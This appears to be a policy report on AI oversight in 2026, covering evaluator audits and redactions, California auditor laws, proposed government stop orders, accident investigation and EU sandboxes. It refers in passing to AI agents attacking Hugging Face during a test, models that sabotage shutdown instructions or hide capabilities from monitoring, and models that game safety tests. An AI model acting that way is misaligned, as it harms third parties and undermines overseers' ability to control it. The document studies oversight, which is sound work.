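METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the top that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for the conclusions. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the confidential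 information.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did a lighter review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from Anthropic's internal report. The terms were worse because Anthropic could have vetoed publication altogether, but the company removed nothing.

| | Hugging Face inquiry, August | Misalignment review, October | Pace of research, November |
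|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Effort | Three people, six days on site | A light review of one document | About 2.5 full-time staff, eleven weeks |
| Developer's control over the text | Could redact | Could redact or veto | Could redact, but METR could say so |
| What the developer removed | Most verbatim reasoning, some figures and context | Nothing | Most of the most informative evidence |

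Giving investigators deep access does not guarantee that the public learns more. The November assessment took about seven times as many working days as the Hugging Face inquiry, yet outsiders can check less of its reasoning. If a company can secretly veto the publication of a bad review, the good reviews it publishes are also weaker evidence, even if it has never used the veto.

The redactions matter for escalation because the pace of research is itself a trigger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An engineer at another company or an official in Sacramento can't examine the evidence to judge which of them was right. METR found that much of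 the redacted material could support several interpretations, so letting more people read it might have helped.

### The developers' case for secrecy

Anthropic argues that publishing some safety information would help malicious actors, and that some of it, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It would rather give a few evaluators deep access and have them publish their evidence and conclusions about risk. This is reasonable for information like a working method for making a pathogen, since publishing it would do more harm than a weak audit.

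The argument about rivals is harder to judge. If a race between developers is dangerous, a document that speeds up Anthropic's rivals makes everyone less safe. But secrecy also protects Anthropic's business, and outsiders can't tell which reason led to a particular redaction. A government official with no stake in the company could read the full version and rule on each disputed passage. Publishing the redacted passages after a delay might also work. METR's estimate implies that Anthropic progressed about twice as fast in the past year as it had before, so a training method worth hiding in November may be much less useful to rivals a year later.

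Developers also worry about theft. An evaluator that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target and probably has a smaller security budget than any of them. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to public models in March and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an opening it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both events as near-misses and spent more on security. Keeping the material on the developer's premises, as OpenAI did, reduces this risk but also lets the developer decide when the investigators must leave.

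### Soft pressure

Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs" so that the labs would keep working with them (*Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases*, CalMatters, republished by Lost Coast Outpost, 2026).

METR had admitted something similar in August. Its investigators wrote that they were aware they might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They said this influenced judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions.

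Refusing payment doesn't remove this pressure, because METR needs access more than it needs fees. It also needs computing power. In six days at OpenAI, the team used about $400,000 of free credits. Most small evaluators couldn't afford to do the same work without free credits from the company they were investigating.

Gyges argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks accountants' rules on independence would probably disqualify it. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that governments place inside banks, but a bank can't remove those supervisors.

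The point about authority is right. The suggestion that METR's presence looks like an attempt to evade oversight is less convincing, because METR has publicly criticised Anthropic and kept its access. In May, METR (2026) found that a section of Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because the section relied on a survey that was weak evidence about overall risk. By August, METR was working inside the company with more access than before.

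Financial auditing has had the problem for much longer. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year over accounts that Andersen had approved. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a board to inspect audit firms and banning the firms from selling most consulting services to companies they audit. Companies still pay their auditors. No equivalent board inspects METR or its competitors.

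Accountants also have agreed methods, so an investor who knows roughly what an auditor did doesn't need to see the company's invoices. Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI safety because nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and a model may have learned to do well on the tests. Until that changes, an auditor's verdict without its evidence is mostly an expert opinion, and redactions are a bigger problem for readers of AI audits than they would be for investors.

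### California's two laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on auditors on 9 September 2026. The first, SB 813, creates the designation "independent verification organisation". *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary, and developers do not have to hire one of these organisations before developing or releasing a model.

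*SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires the state's Government Operations Agency to write the criteria for designating organisations. The criteria must cover technical expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the company. An organisation may take payment at market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result. The agency must also set out how it could suspend or end a designation. The grounds to consider include dishonest reports and lapses in cybersecurity.

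A developer might volunteer for an audit because it could help defend against a lawsuit. Under one clause, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit met the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. However, the plaintiff may then ask for the audit's findings.

The second law, AB 1405, covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct these audits. Under the rules reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor can't examine its own work or assign anyone who held a relevant job at the company in the past year. The auditor's staff can't negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. An earlier draft also barred them from taking one for a year afterwards, but the final law doesn't.

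AB 1405's rule against auditing one's own work could affect firms hired after an incident. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company engaged CrowdStrike partly to help identify changes to its technology and procedures. A registered auditor that had materially designed such a change could not later audit it. The law would probably not cover METR's inquiry, because it examined what agents did and not whether OpenAI's controls complied with a statute.

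Registered auditors must describe each deficiency, suggest remedies where appropriate, and list any important gaps in the access they got, so restrictions like OpenAI's would appear in every report. But the report goes to the company, and the law doesn't require the auditor to send a bad finding to the state. The law provides no penalty for a company that fails an audit, though an auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration and be referred to the attorney general.

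At a hearing covered by Citizen Portal, a supporter of a registry for AI auditors compared them with financial auditors. The California Chamber of Commerce called the registry premature because there are no objective standards for judging an auditor's quality. Cotra has a similar concern about standards, but she proposes publishing more evidence.

The scheme's cost could also favour large firms. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) estimated that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If the final scheme costs as much and fees have to cover it, each auditor would pay $250,000 to $500,000 if 20 register, or $10,000 to $20,000 if 500 do.

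### Licences and assigned auditors

Within days, on 18 September, Newsom moved up two deadlines through the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The deadline for the SB 813 criteria moved from January 2028 to May 2027, and the one for the registry from January 2029 to December 2027. The ban on unregistered audits still starts in 2029. In the order, Newsom also asked for advice on placing verification organisations inside large developers, and on having outsiders verify the safety frameworks and risk assessments that companies file.

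In November, a panel of four experts recommended that California make independent audits mandatory. The state would license the auditors and could revoke the licence of any auditor that lost its independence or technical competence. The panel also asked the state to consider having officials assign auditors to companies. It suggested a surcharge on audit fees to fund a public computing service. The surcharge would make more sense once audits are mandatory, because it would discourage companies from getting voluntary ones.

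Assigning auditors to companies addresses soft pressure directly, because the auditors don't have to please a company to win or keep its business. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where Esther Duflo and three other economists ran a trial with 473 factories. The factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. About half of them, chosen at random, were instead assigned auditors who were paid from a common fund and subject to rechecks. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the legal limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

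The trial changed several things at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of assignment. A pollution reading is also much easier to recheck than a judgement about a model's motives. California could get closer to the Gujarat arrangement by having a second team repeat part of an audit on the same transcripts.

There may be too few qualified people to assign. Among those who wrote or advised on *Trust but Verify*, a report on California's law by Ziosi and colleagues, one has since moved to Anthropic, another to OpenAI, and a third to the state office that receives incident reports. Strict rules about past employers could therefore exclude many of the qualified people. Developers would also have to show secrets to people they hadn't chosen, so they should be able to object to an auditor with poor security. An official should decide whether the objection is genuine.

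### An accident board for AI

An audit checks whether a company's controls are adequate, while an accident investigation starts from something that went wrong. According to The Decoder, METR proposed after the Hugging Face break-in that companies log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, including the "motives" behind an agent's behaviour. METR had already documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. GovAI recommends compulsory investigations, which would also need somebody to run them.

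The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes but cannot fine anyone or ground an aircraft. It is taxpayer-funded, can subpoena evidence, and publishes its findings with recommendations to regulators and companies. US law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages, so witnesses have one less reason to withhold information.

The board needs manufacturers' engineers, who know the machine best, and lets them help establish the facts. But the board leads the inquiry and can remove a company from it, whereas at OpenAI the company could end the visit. In 2018, the board removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash involving its Autopilot system after Tesla released information about the crash without approval.

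An AI board with similar powers could have asked about the decisions of 27 June and required OpenAI to preserve the main model for tests in an isolated environment. It would need its own computing power and staff who could read agents' transcripts. The severity scale would have to be set so that the board investigated only a few cases a year.

It would also need to work faster than the transport board. A major air crash investigation often takes a year or more, and by then an AI developer may have replaced the model several times. The board usually publishes preliminary facts within about a month, before it knows the cause. After an AI incident, other companies might change what they do because of an early report like this rather than the final one.

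## When a government can order an AI system stopped

The Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft, a power the US transport safety board lacks. In March 2019, it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after the second of two crashes that killed 346 people. No US agency clearly has an equivalent power over AI models in general. The European Union has given its officials such a power, and in late 2026 California and several members of Congress were trying to create similar ones.

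### Powers already in force

The EU's AI Act divides the power to order an AI system stopped between the European Commission and national authorities, which deal with AI systems such as hiring software. Under Article 79, a national authority that finds a system risky and in breach of the Act can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. Withdrawing a system means ending its supply, while recalling it means getting it back from customers or disabling it. If the company doesn't comply, the authority can ban the system in its own country, and other governments then have three months to object. The Act's main duties for high-risk systems don't start until December 2027, so authorities will find fewer breaches to act on before then.

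The Commission deals with general-purpose models. Since August 2026, Article 93 has allowed it to "request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a provider that refuses. The provider normally gets at least ten working days to respond first, though officials can skip that step in an emergency. The bigger weakness is that these orders cover only what a company supplies to others. If an unreleased model is attacking other firms from its developer's own machines, there is nothing on the market to withdraw. The Commission can also demand safeguards after an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, and that power might extend beyond what a company supplies to others.

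Italian officials used privacy law to stop an AI product quickly. On 30 March 2023, the country's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. The service returned four weeks later with clearer privacy notices and age checks.

American recall law works best when the AI is part of something an agency already regulates. In December 2023, after a federal investigation, Tesla recalled about two million cars because its Autopilot system did too little to keep drivers attentive. Owners kept their cars, and Tesla sent out new software.

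Medical devices, which include some diagnostic AI, come under a stricter rule. If the Food and Drug Administration finds a reasonable probability that a device would cause death or serious harm to health, it must order the maker to stop distributing the device immediately and tell hospitals to stop using it. The maker can get a hearing within ten days, and the agency then decides whether to require a full recall.

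A licence makes stopping a company easier still, because the company needs permission to operate and the state can take that permission away.

### How California took Cruise off the road

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car. The car belonged to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran a robotaxi service in the city. The car braked hard, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car began pulling over to the kerb with the woman still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at around 7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

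The next day, Cruise staff met officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which had issued the company's permits. More than 100 Cruise employees already knew about the dragging. The DMV says the video Cruise staff showed ended when the car first stopped, and that nobody mentioned the dragging. Cruise said it had played the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, later concluded that staff had meant to show everything but that a bad internet connection had probably hampered the playback. It also concluded that staff had chosen not to describe the dragging aloud.

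The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency and obtained the full video on 13 October. On 24 October, it suspended both permits that let Cruise run cars without a driver, with immediate effect and no end date. Its grounds were that the cars weren't safe for public roads and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise kept its permit to test cars with a human at the wheel.

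The order applied only in California, but two days later Cruise took its driverless cars off the road in other states too. In November, it recalled the software in 950 cars, and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned. In December, it dismissed nine other executives and laid off about 900 people, roughly a quarter of its staff. A year later, the company admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise, which never ran a driverless service in California again. General Motors cited growing competition and the cost of expanding, so the suspension was probably only part of the reason.

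The suspension took effect at once, but it came 22 days after the crash. The cars kept driving until then, and for half of that time the DMV didn't have the full video. A company that withholds information can therefore delay even a regulator with strong powers.

Once the DMV had the facts, it could suspend Cruise's permits without proving that another crash was coming, because Cruise had to satisfy the department that its cars were safe. Misleading the department was also a ground for suspension. California doesn't require AI developers to hold a permit to train or release a model, so the state has no permit to suspend.

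### Suing OpenAI four months later

After the agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the state's recourse was to sue. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, brought a case against OpenAI in November 2026. Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) reports the central allegation, that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by failing to put proper safeguards and monitoring in place.

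A court can penalise a company and order it to change how it operates. A judge can sometimes act before harm occurs by issuing a temporary restraining order within a day or so, but someone must first bring evidence of the danger. That evidence may not be available in time. In July, for example, nobody knew whose agents were attacking Hugging Face until the attack was over.

The suit could still give staff who are unsure about a test a stronger reason to stop it, if the court holds developers responsible for attacks that their agents carry out without instructions. It may also produce evidence that METR's terms prevented it from obtaining, because lawyers for the state can seek internal documents and question staff under oath about why the test continued after 27 June. That could take years, and much of the evidence may never become public if OpenAI settles early.

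### California's containment protocol and stop order

In 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) describes how alarm over rogue AI incidents led him to revive the idea of a kill switch in September 2026.

The state published the result, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. California's Government Operations Agency prepared it in consultation with the state's Office of Emergency Services and the four experts mentioned earlier, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

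Most of the work would fall on the companies. Each would need a risk containment protocol, a prepared way to limit or stop a model at four points:

- **Compute:** the machines and power that the model runs on
- **Agents:** the jobs it is carrying out, and the accounts those jobs use
- **Internal access:** who inside the company can use it
- **Deployment:** its availability to customers

Newsweek notes that the report describes this as a layered system rather than a single on-off switch, which makes it more usable. If an unreleased model escapes from a test, the company can act on the first three layers without affecting its customers. If members of the public are misusing a released model, it can start with the deployment layer.

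An outside auditor would test the protocol, and a senior company official would certify it. The test is more valuable, because companies can be wrong about their own shutdowns, as OpenAI was in July. An auditor could have the company stop a harmless model and all its derivatives, then search for anything still running. The certification would add to this if a false one had consequences. American executives, for example, have risked prison since 2002 for knowingly certifying false company accounts.

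Government officials could order an AI system stopped if they had credible reason to fear an imminent catastrophe and the company could not or would not act. The order would take effect at once and stay in force while a court reviewed it.

Under the second condition, a company can avoid the order by stopping the system voluntarily. The condition also leaves officials less to decide, since they can ask the company to demonstrate that the system is off. They should insist on this demonstration, because a company that mistakenly reports a complete shutdown would otherwise appear to have met the condition.

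The report also proposes a standby power to cap research in which AI systems develop more powerful versions of themselves. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, which would help officials judge whether a cap was needed.

None of this is law, and the legislature doesn't return until 7 December. Lost Coast Outpost reports that governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with legislators to put "real shutdown authority into law".

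### The proposals in Congress

The FRONTIER Act contains the most detailed power to stop an AI system. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the version she and Jay Obernolte introduced in July. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, deployment or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill uses nearly the same thresholds for deaths and damage as the state laws.

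The Secretary could act in two steps. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and lasts up to 45 days. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too imminent to wait. A final order needs a written finding and lasts up to 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding. Every order must state the conditions for lifting it. The developer can ask for a quick hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to the federal courts in Washington.

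In November, Trahan published an updated outline but not yet a new text. The July bill barred states from imposing new duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the update would keep state laws that protect people more and override weaker ones. The change matters for California's plan because the July bill didn't list stop orders among its prohibitions but might well have blocked the compulsory audits that test whether a company can stop its model.

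Also in July, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require companies to keep the ability to stop a model from answering, cut off its users and shut it down fully. It would cover models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that can cause catastrophic harm, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). House Democrats have since elected Lieu chair of their caucus, and he wants Congress to pass the bill before the new members arrive in January.

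The SAFE AI Act is at an earlier stage. Its sponsors, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, released an outline on 19 November. Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes a "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". States could adopt stronger rules.

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, calls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for compulsory risk assessments and outside testing, and for a government power to block risky training. He would also make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. His proposal depends less on an emergency than the others here, because officials could act before a dangerous model exists. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports an unfavorable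 reception outside Anthropic. One obvious suspicion is that a leading company would benefit from rules that slow its rivals.

As of early December 2026, the positions are:

| Power | Status | Trigger | Who decides | What an order can cover | Checks on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Enacted | A breach of the Act, or serious concern about systemic risk | European Commission | Supply of a general-purpose model in the EU | Company normally responds first; EU courts |
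| California report | Proposed; no bill yet | Credible reason to fear an imminent catastrophe, and a company that cannot or will not act | State officials | Immediate shutdown | Court review while the order is in force |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed; July bill, November outline | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | Development, deployment and internal use | Time limits, hearing, federal courts, notice to Congress |
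| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed; in committee | A system that can cause catastrophic harm | Secretary of Homeland Security | Slowdown or shutdown of systems offered to others | Consultation with the Commerce Secretary and the intelligence chief |
| SAFE AI Act | Proposed; outline only | Serious and immediate danger | Federal government | Dangerous frontier models | "Due process", with the bill text to come |
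| Amodei's plan | Proposed; not a bill | Training that assessments show to be risky | Federal government | Training | Outside testing |

The penalties also differ, which could affect whether a company obeys. Defying an emergency order under the AI Kill Switch Act would cost up to $20 million a day. A company whose model earns $500 million a year takes in about $1.4 million a day from it and would have to obey, but one whose model earns $20 billion a year takes in about $55 million a day and could pay the fine and carry on. The FRONTIER Act's fine is lower, up to $10 million per violation per day, but wilful violations would also be crimes, so a company would find it much harder to treat defiance as a business expense.

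### None of them fits the Hugging Face attack

Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, but the bill probably would not have covered that incident. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties, and only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The attack began inside a test, and most of the agents ran on an unreleased model.

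The FRONTIER Act covers internal use, but the attack fell far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the bill's strongest provisions, including the emergency authority, apply only at the catastrophic level. Because of the incident, Rep. Suhas Subramanyam wants the bill to include rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

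California's order would have met neither condition. Nobody had good reason to expect a catastrophe, and OpenAI began stopping the models itself once it understood what was happening.

It's reasonable to reserve the strongest power for worse events than this one, but smaller incidents then need other remedies. Testing containment protocols is probably the best one available. The CalMatters opinion piece *California Takes Action on AI Safety with Kill Switch* (2026) argues for rules on "delegated authority", the decisions an AI system may make without asking anyone. Such rules apply before an agent acts, so they don't depend on an official learning of the danger in time.

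### Stopping first and hearing the company later

The argument for immediate orders is that AI agents can do serious damage in less time than a hearing takes. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about three days, so an official who had to give ten working days' notice could not have ordered a stop before it ended.

American law already allows emergency stop orders in other fields. In 1981, the Supreme Court upheld a statute that let federal inspectors immediately close a surface mine that put the public in imminent danger, because the owner could get a prompt hearing afterwards. Courts would probably uphold a stop order for AI if it also required imminent danger to the public and gave the owner a prompt hearing afterwards.

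The speed of the hearing matters a great deal. Suppose officials wrongly stop a model that earns $20 billion a year. If the provisional order ran for its full 45 days, the company would lose about $2.5 billion in revenue, which is more than the FRONTIER Act's threshold for catastrophic property damage. If the decision came after ten days, as in the rule for medical devices, the loss would be about $550 million. Lost revenue isn't the same as harm to society, since customers may switch to another supplier, but it shows why a developer would fight over the deadline.

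A fast hearing can also favor the company, which knows the model far better than the government does and after ten days may have the only plausible explanation of what happened. Requiring the Secretary to justify the order, as the FRONTIER Act does, could force her to lift a correct one for lack of evidence. A sensible compromise would let her extend the order briefly if the company has not handed over its logs.

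### What counts as an emergency, and who can tell

The AI Kill Switch Act has the loosest wording. It includes a "loss-of-control scenario", which Rozen (2026) describes in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend. A coding agent that deletes the wrong database might qualify, as might thousands of other mistakes each week. Officials would have to ignore nearly all of them, so companies would not know which mistake would lead to an order.

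California's "credible reason" wording has a similar problem. In ordinary English, a 2% chance of a catastrophe is a credible reason to fear one, but an official who ordered a shutdown every time at those odds would be wrong 49 times in 50. Those shutdowns could still be justified if the catastrophe were bad enough and each stop were brief. The law should say so, because otherwise the first needless shutdown will look like incompetence and officials will hesitate to order another.

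The FRONTIER Act gives numbers, but for harm that hasn't happened yet, and nobody can count deaths in advance. Some of the events listed in the AI Kill Switch Act are better triggers. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* mentions a model that sabotages a lawful shutdown instruction or conceals a capability from monitoring. An official could check the first without forecasting anything because, like the nuclear plants' definition of an emergency, it depends on what staff can no longer do.

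Officials may also lack the expertise to judge more complicated cases. Even OpenAI's responders misjudged the message board in June, and a state emergency office that mostly prepares for fires and earthquakes would have less information and less experience with models than they did. Commerce has an advantage because it houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the testing centre at NIST. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI, a company CAISI tests, calls for a stronger CAISI in its proposal for a federal framework.

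The FRONTIER Act tries to supply the missing expertise through independent verification organisations. An organisation that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, which is a long time for something imminent. Only developers with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need to retain one, so a smaller company with a dangerous model might have nobody to make the referral.

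### Hospitals and other dependent users

Shutting down a widely used AI model could disrupt far more than stopping a robotaxi, which strands its passengers for an evening. The same model may be handling a hospital's records and a utility's repair requests. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the AI Kill Switch Act has raised concerns about business continuity.

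This is a good argument for narrow orders. Officials could bar new customers, switch off the model's ability to act as an agent, or keep it running only for essential users. They would need to list those users in advance, with proof that each one's connection is secure. The argument is weaker against having the power at all, because no hospital depends on a model that its developer hasn't released, and unreleased models did much of the damage in the summer of 2026. An order to stop one of those would barely affect outsiders.

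The hardest case is a released model that is both dangerous and essential. An official may have to decide whether to stop it when she is sure this will cause disruption but can only estimate the harm of leaving it running. She will probably wait too long unless the model's users have working fallbacks.

### Models beyond the order's reach

California has jurisdiction over OpenAI and Anthropic because both are headquartered in San Francisco. It has much less control over a developer in China, and neither state nor federal officials can recall open weights that people have already downloaded.

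Governments can block a foreign AI service within their own countries. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January 2026 over its sexualised deepfakes. A block keeps out most casual users, but anyone who disguises their location can get round it, and it doesn't stop agents that attack from abroad. A government needs help to stop those agents, either from the country where the machines running them are located or from the firm that rents the machines out.

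Stopping one company's model could also push its customers towards models that nobody can stop. A business whose service has been cut off has a reason to run an open-weight model on its own computers next time, so officials who use the power often will gradually weaken it. The power is still useful because companies still run the most capable models themselves and can switch them off.

### A power that officials could abuse

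A government that can stop a model for safety reasons could also stop one for political reasons. In early 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop limits on military uses of its models, the Trump administration told federal agencies to stop using them and labelled the company a risk to the military's supply chain. In March, a federal judge in California blocked much of this as probable retaliation. Those measures affected Anthropic's business with the government and its contractors, but a vaguely defined power to stop AI systems would have let officials threaten the rest of its business too.

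A shutdown order from California would raise the same suspicion. Many people expect Newsom to run for president, and his announcement of the California report attacked Trump for leaving AI companies to regulate themselves. If the state stopped a model during a campaign, the company would question the state's motive, however good the evidence was.

The FRONTIER Act has the best protections against misuse of this power. The Secretary must give reasons in writing, Congress receives every order, and no other federal official may restrict a frontier model on the same grounds. An order also lapses unless the Secretary makes a new finding, so a Secretary acting on a grudge would need fresh evidence every few months. California's report relies more on the courts, which are slower but harder for a governor to influence.

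These rules are much better at catching improper orders than failures to issue necessary ones. A Secretary who wants to protect a friendly company can do nothing when its auditor reports a danger. Congress could address this by requiring the auditor to send each referral to the relevant committees as well, and the Secretary to explain any refusal within a few days.

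## How a regulatory sandbox supervises a high-risk system

In a regulatory sandbox, a company can test an AI system for a limited time in return for accepting supervision. Before the first user arrives, officials and the company establish what the system does, whom to call and when the test must stop. Outside a sandbox, an official who receives an emergency referral may never have seen the system before, and would then have to work these things out while it is running.

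The EU has some of the most detailed rules, in Articles 57 to 61 of the AI Act. The chapter that contains them, *Measures in Support of Innovation*, includes the changes made in July 2026.

### A hospital triage system enters a sandbox

Suppose a small European company has written software that ranks patients in an emergency department by how urgently they need a doctor. The Act treats such systems as high-risk.

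The company applies to the authority that runs its country's sandbox. The authority chooses whom to admit, and under Article 58 it should answer within three months. Under the draft rules described in Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation*, small firms get priority and pay nothing, while larger ones may have to cover the authority's costs. Applying gives the company no protection, so if it is already trying the software on patients and one is hurt, the ordinary law applies in full.

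The authority and the company then agree on a sandbox plan, which sets out the objectives, conditions, timeframe, methods and requirements. If the test involves real patients, the plan also has to cover where it will take place, who will take part and how staff will monitor it. A careful plan for the triage software might include these terms:

- The software ranks adults at one hospital for three months, at most 50 a day, and a nurse makes the final decision.
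- The test stops at once if the software puts a patient with a stroke in the least urgent group, or if a nurse can't override it.
- The senior nurse on duty can stop the test without asking the company.
- The company phones a named official within two hours of any stop, and only that official can approve a restart.

The Act doesn't require terms this specific. A plan that provided only for "appropriate monitoring" might satisfy it, but would leave the nurse as unsure of what to do as an engineer whose company refers her to an "appropriate governance function".

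The company also wants to train its software on old patient records, which the hospital collected for treatment. Article 59 allows this reuse in a sandbox if the system serves a substantial public interest in a field such as health, energy or transport, and if anonymised or artificial data would not be enough. A hiring tool would probably not qualify. The company must keep the records in a separate, protected environment, delete them at the end, and be able to stop the processing if it threatens patients' rights. The European Commission's draft rules would have a data protection authority supervise any sandbox project that uses personal data.

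### Testing on real people

Articles 60 and 61 set conditions for testing high-risk systems on real people outside a sandbox. A test can last six months and be extended once for six more. Participants must give informed consent and can leave at any time without giving a reason. Staff must be able to reverse or disregard the system's recommendations. The company needs approval from the market surveillance authority, but if the authority doesn't respond within 30 days, the test counts as approved unless national law rules that out.

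In a sandbox, the authority agrees the terms with the company and would probably start from the same list. Consent is difficult in an emergency department because unconscious patients can't give it. The company could begin by running the software without showing the nurses its rankings, and comparing those rankings with theirs.

The European Union widened this kind of testing in its July amendment. Companies can now test AI in products such as medical devices outside a sandbox, and countries may create similar schemes for cars, aircraft and machinery. Those schemes must copy most of Article 60's conditions but needn't include the one about reversing the system's decisions, presumably because physical actions such as a car's turn can't be undone.

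### If a patient dies

Suppose the software ranks a woman with a stroke as not urgent, a busy nurse accepts the ranking, and the woman dies. The senior nurse stops the test under the plan. The company must report the death as a serious incident and keep the test suspended until it has dealt with the danger. The authority can also suspend the test, temporarily or permanently, or remove the company from the sandbox, and it must inform the EU's AI Office if it does either.

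The woman's family can still sue, because the company remains liable for any damage the experiment causes. But if the company kept to the plan and followed the authority's guidance in good faith, it can't be fined under the AI Act. It would lose that protection if it had been ranking 80 patients a day instead of the planned 50. It avoids fines under other laws, such as those on medical devices or privacy, only if the authorities responsible for those laws were actively involved in the supervision and gave guidance on compliance.

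The company has one less reason to hide a fault from its supervisor, though it may still fear that the family will sue.

It is not entirely clear when an authority can suspend a test. Authorities can suspend "if no effective mitigation is possible", and WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union’s AI Act* (2024) applies that condition both to stopping a test and to removing a company. A company could therefore argue that a test should continue because its engineers will have a repair ready by the evening. The authority keeps its ordinary powers, but it is much easier to rely on a stop condition that the company has already signed. Under the Act, authorities must also use their discretion with the aim of supporting innovation, and officials who have spent months helping a company may be slow to conclude that its product is dangerous.

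### What the exit report is worth

When the test ends, the authority writes an exit report on the company's activities, their results and the lessons learned. If the company asks, the authority also gives it written proof of the activities it completed. Before selling the software, the company still has to show that it meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Those who check this must view the report favourably and use it to speed up their work "to a reasonable extent". Under the draft rules, the report is not a declaration of conformity, according to CADE's *The European Commission launches consultation on draft rules for AI regulatory sandboxes*.

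A hospital considering buying the software may never see the report, because both the company and the authority must agree to publish it. National authorities must publish at least extracts from their annual reports on their sandboxes, which must cover incidents. But the hospital might not learn from these which company's test went wrong.

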